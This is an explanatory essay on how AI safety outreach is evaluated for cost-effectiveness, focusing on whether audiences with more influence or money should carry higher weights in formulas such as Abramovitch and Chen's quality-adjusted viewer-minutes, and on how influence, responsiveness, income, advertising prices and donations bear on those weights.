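# Should reaching influential or high-resource audiences count for more in evaluating AI safety outreach?

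## How outreach about AI risk is evaluated

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Researchers, campaigners and video makers reach people outside the field through short videos, podcasts, newspaper articles, courses and private briefings of lawmakers. Money for this outreach is limited, so funders have to compare different kinds and eventually decide whether a minute of attention from a senator or a rich donor is worth more than a minute from a random person.

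An evaluator who thinks reaching influential or high-resource audiences is worth more can multiply each audience's attention by an audience weight. The reference audience has a weight of 1. If another audience has a weight of 5, one minute of its attention counts for as much as five minutes from the reference audience.

### Who pays, and for what

For about a decade, the main donors focused on elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), they spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions that the risk of human extinction from AI deserved serious attention, and the people this drew in found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Recently, several groups have turned to the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established YouTube creators. One collaboration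 drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Inquirer also reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity.

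Much of the money comes from a few sources. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and is expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gave about $35 million. These totals cover research, policy work and training as well as outreach. One Coefficient programme funds media and communication, along with courses and local groups. Its grants average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

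Funders of outreach have different goals. Some outreach is meant to bring people into the field. BlueDot Impact, for instance, runs beginners' courses for people who might go on to work in it, according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Other outreach aims at political action. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced up to $8 million to rally support for regulation, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Still other outreach seeks only wider awareness, on the theory that people won't ask anyone to solve a problem they have never heard of. One video can serve all three aims, but the viewers who matter most are different for each. A computer science student matters most for recruitment and a legislator or her constituents for political action, while almost any viewer counts toward awareness.

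### Average and marginal cost-effectiveness

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of some result that a unit of money produces. The charity evaluator GiveWell built its reputation on publishing cost-effectiveness estimates for global health, in spreadsheets whose inputs anyone could change. AI safety has very few such estimates. When Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether public ones existed, the researcher Michael Dickens answered that they mostly did not. He said an evaluator would have to make up highly uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results, though he still thought people should try more often. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, added that the field is small, that people share impressions by word of mouth, and that it is hard to publish criticism of people one knows. An earlier Manifund attempt,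 *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, sorted organisations by how they hoped to reduce risk and narrowed the field to six that were seeking donations, but did not rank them because its author was unsure how.

Cost-effectiveness can be estimated as an average, which is everything a project has achieved divided by its total cost, or at the margin, which is what the next dollar would add. For example, if a hypothetical video channel has spent $100,000 and collected 10 million viewer-minutes (one viewer-minute is one person watching for one minute), its average is 100 viewer-minutes per dollar. If another $10,000 would pay for a video that collects 400,000 viewer-minutes, the marginal figure is 40 viewer-minutes per dollar. A donor deciding whether to give that $10,000 should use the marginal figure.

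Averages are much easier to get than marginal estimates, and people use them for marginal decisions anyway. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for training twenty new communicators, cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar for AI safety video so far. That figure comes from existing channels, but the money would go to new creators, some of whom will presumably find no audience.

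### The Abramovitch–Chen framework

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made what they called early work on a GiveWell for AI safety, beginning with video because the numbers were easiest to collect. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), a viewer-minute multiplied by three weights:

QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

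The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes, and the remaining terms are judgements. Abramovitch wrote a script that pulled views and video lengths from YouTube, and assumed the average viewer watches 33% of a video, except where creators sent him their own data.

**Qa, quality of audience,** weights viewers relative to a person drawn at random from the world's population. The weight is higher for viewers who have more influence or resources, or who are at a pivotal point in their careers. Abramovitch's extremes are 0 for someone who will die right after watching and perhaps 1,000,000,000 for an audience consisting only of the President of the United States. Normal values lie between 0.1 and 100 and should centre on 1 to 10. The weight could be negative for a viewer the evaluator would pay to keep away, but Abramovitch suggests ignoring this possibility. He drew on incomes, advertising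 prices and conversations about who had influenced whom to set his own values.

That definition is mostly about influence, meaning how much a person's actions would change what happens with AI. It leaves out responsiveness, which is how much a message raises the chance that the person acts. The President, for example, has a great deal of influence but might not respond to a YouTube video at all.

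**Qf (fidelity of message)** measures how important the message is and how well it gets across. The reference point is the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, who has long explained the subject on YouTube. If an evaluator would give up X minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, that video's Qf is 1/X. Values normally range from 0.01 to 10.

**Qm, alignment of message,** measures how closely a video's message matches the one the evaluator most wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Abramovitch's example, the evaluator's favourite message is "change your career to an AI safety career", and they value "pause AI" half as much. A video arguing for a pause then has a Qm of 0.5, and one arguing for the fastest possible acceleration has a Qm of −1. Importance seems to enter through both Qf and Qm, so a careless evaluator could count it twice.

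In a hypothetical example, a 12-minute video with 100,000 views and 33% watched yields 396,000 viewer-minutes. With a Qa of 4, a Qf of 0.5 and a Qm of 0.75, the weights multiply to 1.5, which gives 594,000 QAVM. If the video cost $10,000, that is about 59 QAVM per dollar. Raising Qa from 4 to 8 would double this result, as would halving the cost or doubling the views. A percentage error in a guessed audience weight therefore distorts the result as much as the same percentage error in a view count, which is far easier to check. When Qm is negative, a more influential audience makes the total worse.

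In the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Chen doubted his reference audience. He thought that using a random human as the baseline might inflate the totals, and suggested a random video watcher or a random US citizen instead. Changing the baseline would divide every Qa by the same number, which would keep the channels in the same order but change any comparison with something outside the scheme. Chen said he was more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of one QAVM.

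### Counting the cost

The denominator is the value of all the resources used, which can be much more than the grants. Abramovitch asked unpaid creators to price their time at a market rate. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, had spent $100,000 and about a year of his own time on videos, with the time valued at another $100,000. Leaving out his time would have doubled his apparent cost-effectiveness. A video by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cost $50,750 in direct spending plus about $75,200 in staff time.

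Michaël Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok, objected to this treatment. He had worked four weeks on a grant at $2,000 a week and wanted to count $8,000. Abramovitch counted $26,000, which covers all thirteen weeks since the first clip. He did so because creators who start out unpaid usually want pay later, and because otherwise anyone could improve their score for a while by not paying themselves. Abramovitch seems right, as long as the minutes also come from all thirteen weeks.

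Abramovitch subtracts advertising and sponsorship revenue from a show's cost. He estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 over two years ($250,000 for production and $250,000 a year for the host's time) and earned $500,000. The net cost is $250,000, so each dollar looks three times as productive as it would without the subtraction. If revenue had reached $750,000, the formula would have divided by zero. Abramovitch concedes that the case "somewhat breaks" his formulas. The average impact per net dollar is a poor guide to what a donation would add to a show that supports itself, though such a show may well be excellent.

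Some channels also buy views through advertising. Abramovitch counts those views because the cost already includes the advertising spending. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, doubted that paid advertisements reach equally good audiences, since those viewers didn't choose to watch, and Chen agreed that they reach worse audiences by default. If they are right, minutes from paid views should still be counted, but with a lower Qa.

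### The Super Bowl comparison

Good AI safety channels, by these estimates, produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. To give a sense of scale, Abramovitch compared them with cruder ways of buying attention. Paying people the global average wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would yield 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos on YouTube costs about $0.03 for a view of some 15 seconds, which yields about 8. (Advertisers would quote that price as a CPM of $30, CPM being the price of a thousand views.)

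Abramovitch's third comparison is a television advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Thirty seconds of airtime in 2025 would have cost $8 million, excluding production, and reached 120 million people. That makes 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar. Because the viewers are mostly American, he gives them an audience weight of perhaps 3, which brings the figure to 22.5. (He gets 24 because he rounds 7.5 up to 8 before multiplying.)

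The audience weight alone triples the advertisement's result, but the advertisement still does much worse than the alternatives. If Qf and Qm are both 1, it would need an audience weight of 20 to break even with a channel that delivers 150 QAVM per dollar, and 40 to break even with one that delivers 300. Even the lower of these is nearly seven times the weight Abramovitch gives American viewers. Many comparisons between channels are much closer, and in those the weight can change which channel comes out ahead.

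### Minutes and results

Global health evaluators count outcomes that matter in themselves, such as quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). In the discussion, the commenter lilly pointed out that viewer-minutes matter only if they lead to something else, and compared QAVMs to the "number of bednets distributed" rather than to cases of malaria averted. Counting nets is still useful because randomised trials have measured how much illness a net prevents, so evaluators can convert the number of nets into illness prevented. Nobody has a comparable conversion rate for minutes of AI safety video.

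Abramovitch more or less accepts the premise. He wrote in reply to another commenter that funders are really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and he treats viewer-minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement. The proxy can be very inaccurate. Trazzi reported that a video by the small channel Siliconversations, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives, led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A ControlAI collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but fewer emails.

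The formula also assumes that every minute counts equally. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, though the hour produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, since people rarely act on a very short clip. It must fall a lot at some point, when an audience has heard the arguments so often that one more message changes little. The formula doesn't account for this saturation.

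Outreach groups can get closer to measuring results by surveying whether people change their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveys people before and after they see its material. Its founder, Otto, reported that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view. Changing one's mind is still some way from writing a letter or starting a new career.

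The bednet objection implies that an evaluator can't set audience weights without first deciding, at least roughly, how attention is supposed to lead to results. Suppose she is comparing computer science students with voters in a state that is about to pass an AI law, and both groups watch the same video. If she wants more safety researchers, she might give the students a weight of 20 and the voters a weight of 1 (the numbers are again invented). If she wants the law to pass, a weight of 1 for the students and 10 for the voters would be more sensible.

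## The case for weighting, and what a weight must measure

An evaluator who has decided how attention should lead to results still needs a reason to think that some people's attention leads to more of them. The argument for weighting has four premises:

1. Funders should value outreach for its effect on what happens with AI.
2. People differ greatly in influence.
3. Influential people aren't so unresponsive to outreach that the difference in influence cancels out.
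4. Evaluators can estimate these differences well enough to do better than they would by treating everyone alike.

If all four are true, giving every audience the same weight will sometimes send money to the wrong outreach.

### Which premises need evidence

A funder whose purpose is to reduce the risk from AI can hardly deny that some minutes of outreach do more than others to reduce it. Someone could object that people have a right to hear about a danger to their lives whether or not they can do anything about it, but that is a moral objection and doesn't affect whether some minutes do more.

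People also clearly differ in influence. For example, a US President can sign an executive order on AI, which almost nobody else can do. It is less clear how much people differ and whether anyone can predict who will be influential. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *A three-factor model of community building* collected some evidence for large differences. (The centre supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.) Incomes range from a few hundred dollars a year to hundreds of millions. The evidence on skilled work is weaker. Organisations in the movement would pay two to seven times as much for a senior hire as for a junior one, and the centre guessed that the full range is at least tenfold, counting people those organisations wouldn't hire. It conceded that luck plays a significant part in success, which makes influence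 harder to predict.

The argument for weighting is most likely to fail on responsiveness. If a group has 100 times the influence of ordinary viewers, its advantage disappears only if a message moves its members a hundredth as much or less. But the responsiveness of a senator who made up her mind years ago may be zero. If the message irritates her, it may be negative, and then her influence makes the outreach worse. Deciding whether influential audiences should count for more therefore requires evidence about how they respond.

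The premise about estimation also needs evidence, and a large funder has tried making such estimates. In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) surveyed 217 people, most of whom did or were considering work to improve the long-term future, and gave each a numerical weight for the expected value of their career. One adviser guessed everyone's weight from résumés, career plans and colleagues' comments. Other advisers added their own numbers where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. Open Philanthropy admitted to "profound uncertainty" about the weights and said it would already change some of them. People with more years in the field tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do impressive things. The advisers kept newcomers' weights closer to the average, which seems right when there is little information about someone.

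A rough guess beats equal treatment only when the true differences are larger than the errors in the guess. Suppose an audience's true weight is 20 and the evaluator might be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, so her guess will fall between 4 and 100. Even the worst of these is better than a weight of 1, which is wrong by a factor of 20. If the true weight is 2, the same method could produce 0.4 or 10, and she would do better to leave the weight at 1. So a rough guess is much safer for comparing legislators with random adults than for comparing two YouTube channels with similar viewers.

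### Equal weights are weights too

An evaluator who distrusts these guesses still can't avoid weighting audiences. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the indices that rank countries by combining many statistics, warns that equal weighting is still weighting. It treats every component as worth the same, and it can disguise the lack of any evidence for that. An evaluator who sets Qa (the audience weight in the Abramovitch–Chen formula) to 1 for everyone has assumed that a minute with the chair of a Senate technology committee is worth as much as a minute with a ten-year-old.

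She also has to decide what to treat equally. After Abramovitch and Chen published their figures for viewer-minutes, Michael Dickens ranked the same channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first, with 217 views per dollar against 36 for the runner-up. When Dickens combined views and minutes with a geometric mean, the clips fell to fifth. Neither calculation favours influential people, but the second gives some credit for time watched as well as for views.

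The OECD points out that weights in an index that adds or multiplies its components work as rates of exchange, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. An audience weight of 5 therefore doesn't mean that these viewers are five times as important. The Centre for Effective Altruism insisted on the same distinction, writing that people with more resources don't "matter any more as people", and worried that its readers would find it hard to keep in mind.

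Weighting audiences assumes that reaching more of one can make up for reaching fewer of another. If an evaluator believes that no number of students could make up for legislators never hearing the argument, she can't express that view with a weight and should set a separate target for legislators.

Another reason to write the numbers down, even questionable ones, is that the alternative is often a questionable hunch that nobody else can check. The Centre for Effective Altruism argued that people who avoid explicit judgements make implicit ones anyway, perhaps using worse signs such as how confident someone seems or how much they resemble the person judging.

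### Deriving the weight

A person's influence, *I*, is how much better things would go with AI if she acted on the message. Her responsiveness, *r*, is how much a minute of the message raises the probability that she acts. The expected effect of that minute is *I* × *r*.

For example, imagine a rich viewer who might give $1,000,000 to AI safety and an ordinary viewer who might give $100. If a minute of video raises the rich viewer's chance of giving by 0.01 percentage points and the ordinary viewer's by 2 percentage points, the expected gains are $100 and $2. The rich viewer is 200 times less responsive, and her minute is still worth 50 times as much. (All these numbers are invented.)

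An audience contains many people, so the evaluator averages this product over the audience and divides by the same average for the reference audience:

Audience weight = average of (*I* × *r*) in the audience ÷ average of (*I* × *r*) in the reference audience

Nobody knows how much one letter to a legislator reduces the risk from AI, but the division cancels that unknown unit, so the evaluator needs only the ratio between one person's influence and another's. If a viewer could act in several ways, such as donating and changing jobs, the evaluator calculates *I* × *r* for each action and adds the results. Because the weight multiplies minutes, the average should be taken over minutes watched, so a viewer who stays for ten minutes counts ten times as much as one who leaves after the first.

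The Centre for Effective Altruism similarly estimated how much good a person does by multiplying their resources, their dedication (the share of those resources they devote to helping) and realization (how much good each unit does). In its example, someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives 10% to a charity that provides a year of healthy life for $1,000 produces five healthy years for every year of work.

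That product describes how much good someone is doing, but outreach should get credit only for the change it makes. A researcher who already spends her whole career on AI safety would score very highly on the centre's three factors, but an introductory video about AI risk would barely change what she does. The centre therefore measured an intervention by the value a person produces afterwards minus the value she would have produced without it. Audience weights need the same subtraction, which *r* includes. An evaluator who looks only at who is watching will tend to overrate audiences who already agree.

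### Why the factors can't be averaged separately

Evaluators often get their estimates of influence and responsiveness from separate sources. They might estimate an audience's average influence from data on jobs and incomes, estimate its average responsiveness from a survey, and multiply the two. This gives the wrong answer whenever influential viewers respond differently from the rest.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

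| Group | Share of viewers | Influence | Responsiveness | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | 99% | 1 | 2% | 0.0198 |
| Influential viewers | 1% | 100 | 0.5% | 0.0050 |
| Whole audience | 100% | 1.99 (average) | 1.985% (average) | 0.0248 |

The true average of influence times responsiveness is 0.0248. Multiplying average influence by average responsiveness instead gives 1.99 × 0.01985, or about 0.0395, which is about 59% too high. This shortcut in effect treats the influential 1% as nearly as responsive as everyone else, when they are only a quarter as responsive. If the reference audience consists entirely of ordinary viewers, its average is 0.02, so the correct weight is 1.24, but the shortcut gives almost 2.

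The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In this example the covariance is negative. If the influential viewers had a responsiveness of 4% instead, it would be positive, the true average would be 0.0598, and multiplying the averages would give a result about a third too low. The error cancels only if the reference audience has the same proportional error, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

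The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that its three factors had no strong negative correlations. It thought positive correlations were more likely, because intelligent people may both command more resources and use them better. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to outreach, because powerful people are busy and hear from many advocates. A negative correlation between influence and responsiveness seems at least as plausible as a positive one.

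Open Philanthropy's survey gives a real example of the covariance, because weighting changed the results where respondents with high weights answered differently from everyone else. Open Philanthropy asked respondents how much each of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms had helped or hindered their positive impact. It converted each answer into points and, correctly, multiplied them by that respondent's weight before adding them up. It found that weighting usually made little difference for broad categories of influence. But OpenAI did far better in the weighted results than in the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact, though one might discount what people say about their own employer.

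Evaluators can split an audience into groups, such as legislative staff, computer science students and everyone else, and estimate both influence and responsiveness for each group. Even rough guesses for three groups avoid an error that would remain if evaluators used precise averages for the whole audience.

### Keeping the audience apart from the message

A weight that includes responsiveness can overlap with Qf, which depends partly on how well the message gets across. A receptive audience could therefore raise both Qa, because its members are easy to persuade, and Qf, because they received the message well.

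The evaluator can avoid double counting by changing one thing at a time. To set Qa, she imagines both audiences watching the same reference video and compares the effects. To set Qf, she keeps the actual audience and compares the actual video with the reference video. Suppose a minute of an average Robert Miles video is worth 6 times as much with students as with random people, because the students have 3 times the influence and are twice as responsive. Another video works half as well on the same students. Then Qa is 6, Qf is 0.5, and each minute gets a combined weight of 3. If she had instead compared the students' reaction to the new video with random people's reaction to Miles, she would have found no difference and set Qf to 1. The combined weight would then have been 6, because the students' responsiveness was counted twice.

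Success stories make it hard to separate the quality of an audience from the quality of the videos it watches. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 partly because three people told him they work in AI safety thanks to Miles's videos. Their career choices could be due to who the viewers were, how good the videos were, or both. If the videos are unusually good, the weight of 12 may partly reflect their quality.

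A high correlation between Qa and Qf wouldn't prove that this has happened. In an OECD example, an index of how ready countries are for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but the two could still measure different things. Qa and Qf may be correlated just because clear technical videos attract technical viewers, so the evaluator has to look at what went into each number.

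80,000 Hours compared an hour spent watching its AI in Context videos with an hour spent reading its website. It noted that video viewers are much less likely to belong to its target audience and probably engage less deeply, but also that fewer of them would have found the organisation anyway. Whether viewers belong to the target audience is part of Qa, and so is whether they would have found the organisation anyway, since that affects responsiveness. Depth of engagement has more to do with the medium. 80,000 Hours thought a video hour might be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of a reading hour. Even at 1/300, the cost per adjusted hour was towards the low end of what the organisation considers worthwhile for its programmes, so it could make its decision without narrowing the estimate.

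### One minute with the President

Abramovitch gives the US President an audience weight of perhaps 1,000,000,000. Robert Miles reported that people had watched his channel for 46,387,800 minutes. At Abramovitch's audience weight of 12, that comes to about 557 million weighted minutes before the other factors. One minute of the President's attention would count for almost twice as much as all that viewing. Miles's appearances on the channel Computerphile add an estimated 97 million minutes. If those get the same weight, matching the total would take a little under two minutes of the President's attention.

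That isn't automatically absurd, since Presidents do have extraordinary power. But if the world's roughly 8 billion people were all equally responsive, a weight of 1 billion would mean that the President held one-eighth of all human influence over AI, which might be defensible. If the President were ten times less responsive than other people, the same weight would require him to hold 125% of all human influence. Treating influence as shares of a fixed total is crude, because two people can each be indispensable to the same law, but it is still a useful check. The figure seems to fit a President who is about as easy to persuade as anyone else and who then acts on what he has heard.

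In a real case reported by Fortune (2023), President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The film runs for 163 minutes, so even with a fidelity of 0.01, the bottom of Abramovitch's normal range, one presidential viewing would count as 1.63 billion weighted minutes, nearly three times the total for Miles's entire channel.

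It is very doubtful that the film did this. Reed's remark doesn't rule out that Biden was already worried, and by the same account Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and heard a demonstration of voice cloning. Drezner was sceptical of such anecdotes in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. If the order would have been the same without the film, the film contributed nothing, however powerful its viewer. The President's influence may well be enormous, but a weight of a billion is justified only when a decision is still open and the message could change it, which a fixed weight for "the President" can't reflect.

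### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height, and influence over AI probably does too. In such a distribution, almost nobody is close to the average, and a single person can change the average a lot.

These tails arise partly because impact is the product of several factors. The Centre for Effective Altruism thought that resources, dedication and realization each vary more than tenfold, even within its own community. If the factors don't strongly offset each other, some people will have at least a thousand times the expected impact of others. The weights in the Open Philanthropy survey were similarly skewed, with most respondents below 100 and a few far above, although the team had already selected all the respondents for promising careers.

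Abramovitch thinks a weight above 100 is hard to justify for any video with more than about 50,000 views. But suppose a video has 50,000 viewers who all watch for equally long, and one of them is the President, with a weight of 1 billion. The President alone raises the average weight to 20,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the President is watching adds 20 to the expected average, which is more than the total weight given to Miles's audience. If the normal range is right, either the President practically never watches such videos or the presidential weight is far too high.

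Surveying viewers won't necessarily reveal their average weight. Suppose a video has 100,000 viewers, of whom ten have a weight of 50,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. The true average is about 6. If the creator surveys 500 viewers at random, there is about a 95% chance that she will miss all ten and estimate the average at 1, which is six times too low. If her sample includes one of the ten, her estimate will be about 101, which is roughly seventeen times too high.

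Creators can instead look for notable viewers by name. Chen argued that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has the strongest audience of all because heads of state and the heads of very large companies are on record as fans. 80,000 Hours noticed that the channels of the musician Jacob Collier and the YouTuber Ali Abdaal had subscribed to AI in Context, though it already knew Abdaal. Such names are useful evidence, but looking for them favours famous people and could miss a committee staffer who drafts AI bills and watches every episode.

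Another method is to ask the people who matter what they watched. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all of them at two San Francisco gathering places, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Every one of them mentioned Miles first. Trazzi wondered whether Abramovitch had reversed the inference, from "valuable people watch Miles" to "people who watch Miles are valuable". Suppose 1,000 future safety researchers all watch a certain channel. They make up 10% of its audience if it has 10,000 viewers, and 0.1% if it has a million. The audience weight should be very different in the two cases, even though the researchers are equally enthusiastic in both.

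Open Philanthropy's survey also started from selected people, and it offers some evidence against assuming the most extreme tails. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team had initially found it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times as much impact on the respondents as the rest. The data looked substantially flatter. The best of the 34 influences scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the total. The scoring probably flattened the results somewhat, since respondents chose from a fixed scale and could use its top rating only three times, so an influence that changed someone's life might score the same as one that helped a lot. Still, even if some people matter far more than others, the differences between projects needn't be as large, because most projects reach a mixture of people.

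An evaluator can reduce this problem by leaving very powerful viewers out of the average. A funder who has good reason to think that a particular minister watches a podcast can estimate the value of reaching that minister separately, including how responsive the minister might be, and then check whether the podcast would merit funding without that value. Open Philanthropy dropped the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, and its main results hardly changed. When the weights have a heavy tail, dropping the few highest is a harder test.

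## Setting weights by income, advertising prices and donations

Money is a natural starting point for setting audience weights because it is easier to measure than most kinds of influence. An evaluator can compare viewers' incomes or what advertisers pay to reach them, or estimate how much they might donate.

### Income

The simplest method divides an audience's average income by the world average. Abramovitch used GDP per person, which he put at about $86,000 in the US and $12,000 worldwide, so the average American gets a weight of about 7. He and Chen considered this a decent approximation but worried that it was too controversial and that it didn't quite capture what they meant, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

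Suppose the student lives on $12,000 a year and the developer earns $240,000 (both figures are invented). The income method gives them weights of 1 and 20. Anyone who shares Abramovitch's preference must think the student's future work outweighs a twentyfold difference in income.

The weights Abramovitch used are much closer together than incomes are. He gave every channel at least 2, because people who watch videos have internet access and free time and so are better off than the average human. He gave the mostly American audience of the Super Bowl a 3, when the income method would give it 7. According to Trazzi, he gave the podcast Cognitive Revolution a 6, which is less than the income method would give random Americans. He gave Trazzi's TikTok audience a 2. Trazzi reported that 33% of that audience is in the US, so the income method would give it at least 2.3 even if the other viewers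 earned nothing.

An income ratio is the correct weight only if influence rises in proportion to income and everyone is equally responsive. Even donations don't rise in proportion to income, because people give from what they have left after living costs. If an American with $86,000 needs $60,000 to live on and someone with $12,000 needs $11,000 (again invented), they have $26,000 and $1,000 to spare, a ratio of 26. For other actions, such as talking to friends about AI, income may make no difference.

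### Advertising prices

Advertisers lose money if they misjudge who is watching, so the prices they pay are useful evidence about audiences. Drew Spartz of AI Species called CPM, the price per thousand views, a "pretty objective metric" of a creator's influence over an audience. In the discussion under Abramovitch and Chen's estimates, he said YouTube advertisements earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video. Sponsors, who pay a creator directly to promote something, usually pay 5 to 10 times as much. Short videos earn 10 to 100 times less from both advertisements and sponsorships.

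Trazzi reported an average CPM of $14.80 for his YouTube channel, The Inside View. According to a website he found, this was near the top of the range in Britain and the US, and he took this as support for an audience weight of at least 6.

Trazzi's and Spartz's figures measure different things, so Trazzi's higher figure doesn't show that his viewers are worth more. His figure is what advertisers pay per thousand views that include an advertisement. Spartz gave the amount he received per thousand views, with or without advertisements, which he said was about $4 on his shortest video and $7 on his longest. If half of Trazzi's views included advertisements and he kept half of the money (both proportions are invented), he would earn $3.70 per thousand views, slightly less than Spartz made on his shortest video.

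Prices per view also need to be converted into prices per minute, because the audience weight multiplies minutes. Spartz's shortest video ran for 10 minutes and his longest for 40. If people watched a third of each, the long video earned about 53 cents per thousand viewer-minutes and the short one $1.20, even though the long video earned more per view and both probably had much the same audience. People usually watch a smaller share of long videos, which would narrow the gap. The conversion also reduces the penalty for very short clips. Someone who watches 30 seconds of a clip watches for about a seventh as long as someone who watches a third of the 10-minute video, so a price 10 to 100 times lower per view is only about 1.5 to 15 times lower per minute.

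Even a price per minute mixes several things together. The most an advertiser can afford to pay for a thousand views is:

1,000 × chance that a view leads to a sale × profit per sale

A stockbroker who makes $150 from each new account and gets one account for every 10,000 views can pay up to $15 per thousand views. A T-shirt seller who makes $4 per shirt and sells one for every 1,000 views can pay only $4. Weighting by price would make the broker's audience count almost four times as much, even though the T-shirt seller's viewers are ten times as likely to act. The price difference comes from the advertisers' margins and from how much money the viewers have to spend.

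Format also affects revenue. Spartz earned more per view on the 40-minute video because YouTube showed more advertisements in it. The creator's influence over the audience matters too, and probably explains much of the premium for sponsorships. A sponsor pays 5 to 10 times as much as an ordinary advertiser to reach the same viewers, so the premium can't reflect who they are. Spartz also thought that people who make only short videos can rarely get their viewers to buy anything, let alone join a protest. This persuasiveness belongs in Qf (fidelity of message), so an evaluator who sets Qa from sponsorship prices risks counting it twice.

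The most relevant advertisers may be those who want to hire the viewers. Abramovitch pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street pays millions to reach potential traders through the mathematics channel Stand-up Maths and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, neither of which has an enormous audience. AI safety groups also want to reach mathematically able young people, as future researchers, so Jane Street's spending is a better guide for them than a T-shirt seller's. But the firm pays according to how much a trader earns for it, and it may be competing with AI safety groups for the same people.

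Advertising prices are therefore most useful when one buyer pays two shows for the same kind of promotion. If Jane Street paid one podcast four times as much per listener as another for the same one-minute message, that would be decent evidence that the first has more potential traders in its audience. Comparing Trazzi's $14.80 with someone else's sponsorship fee is much less informative.

### Donations

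Evaluators can also estimate directly how much money a message would raise and what that money would achieve. For each viewer, they multiply the amount she could give by how much the message raises her chance of giving it, and by the value of one more dollar to AI safety.

Here is an invented comparison between a podcast for technology founders and a general-interest channel. For simplicity, everyone watches or listens for equally long.

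| Group | Share of audience | Could give | Rise in chance of giving, per minute | Expected gift per audience minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast: rich founders | 0.1% | $500,000 | 0.001 percentage points | $0.005 |
| Podcast: everyone else | 99.9% | $200 | 0.001 percentage points | $0.002 |
| General channel | 100% | $100 | 0.002 percentage points | $0.002 |

If every donated dollar is equally valuable, the podcast raises $0.007 per minute and the channel $0.002, so the podcast's audience gets a weight of 3.5 relative to the channel's. More than two-thirds of the podcast's $0.007 comes from the one listener in a thousand who is a rich founder. If only one in 5,000 were, the weight would fall to 1.5.

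Since the result is in dollars, the evaluator can compare it with the cost of the outreach. If each dollar spent on the podcast buys 150 minutes of listening, it brings in $1.05 in donations and barely pays for itself. The income and advertising methods produce only ratios, so the evaluator can't use them to judge whether either show is worth funding.

The hardest input is the value of one more dollar, which depends on how much money the field already has and who controls it.

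### How concentrated the funding is

The 13 funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $566 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving provided 72% of it. They expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with Coefficient's share falling to 54%, partly because the new OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million. These totals are rough because some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice, and some 2026 figures are targets.

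Counting organisations understates how concentrated the money is. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main funders, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes. But other donors are becoming more important. Coefficient directed over $200 million from them in 2025, more than double the previous amount, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

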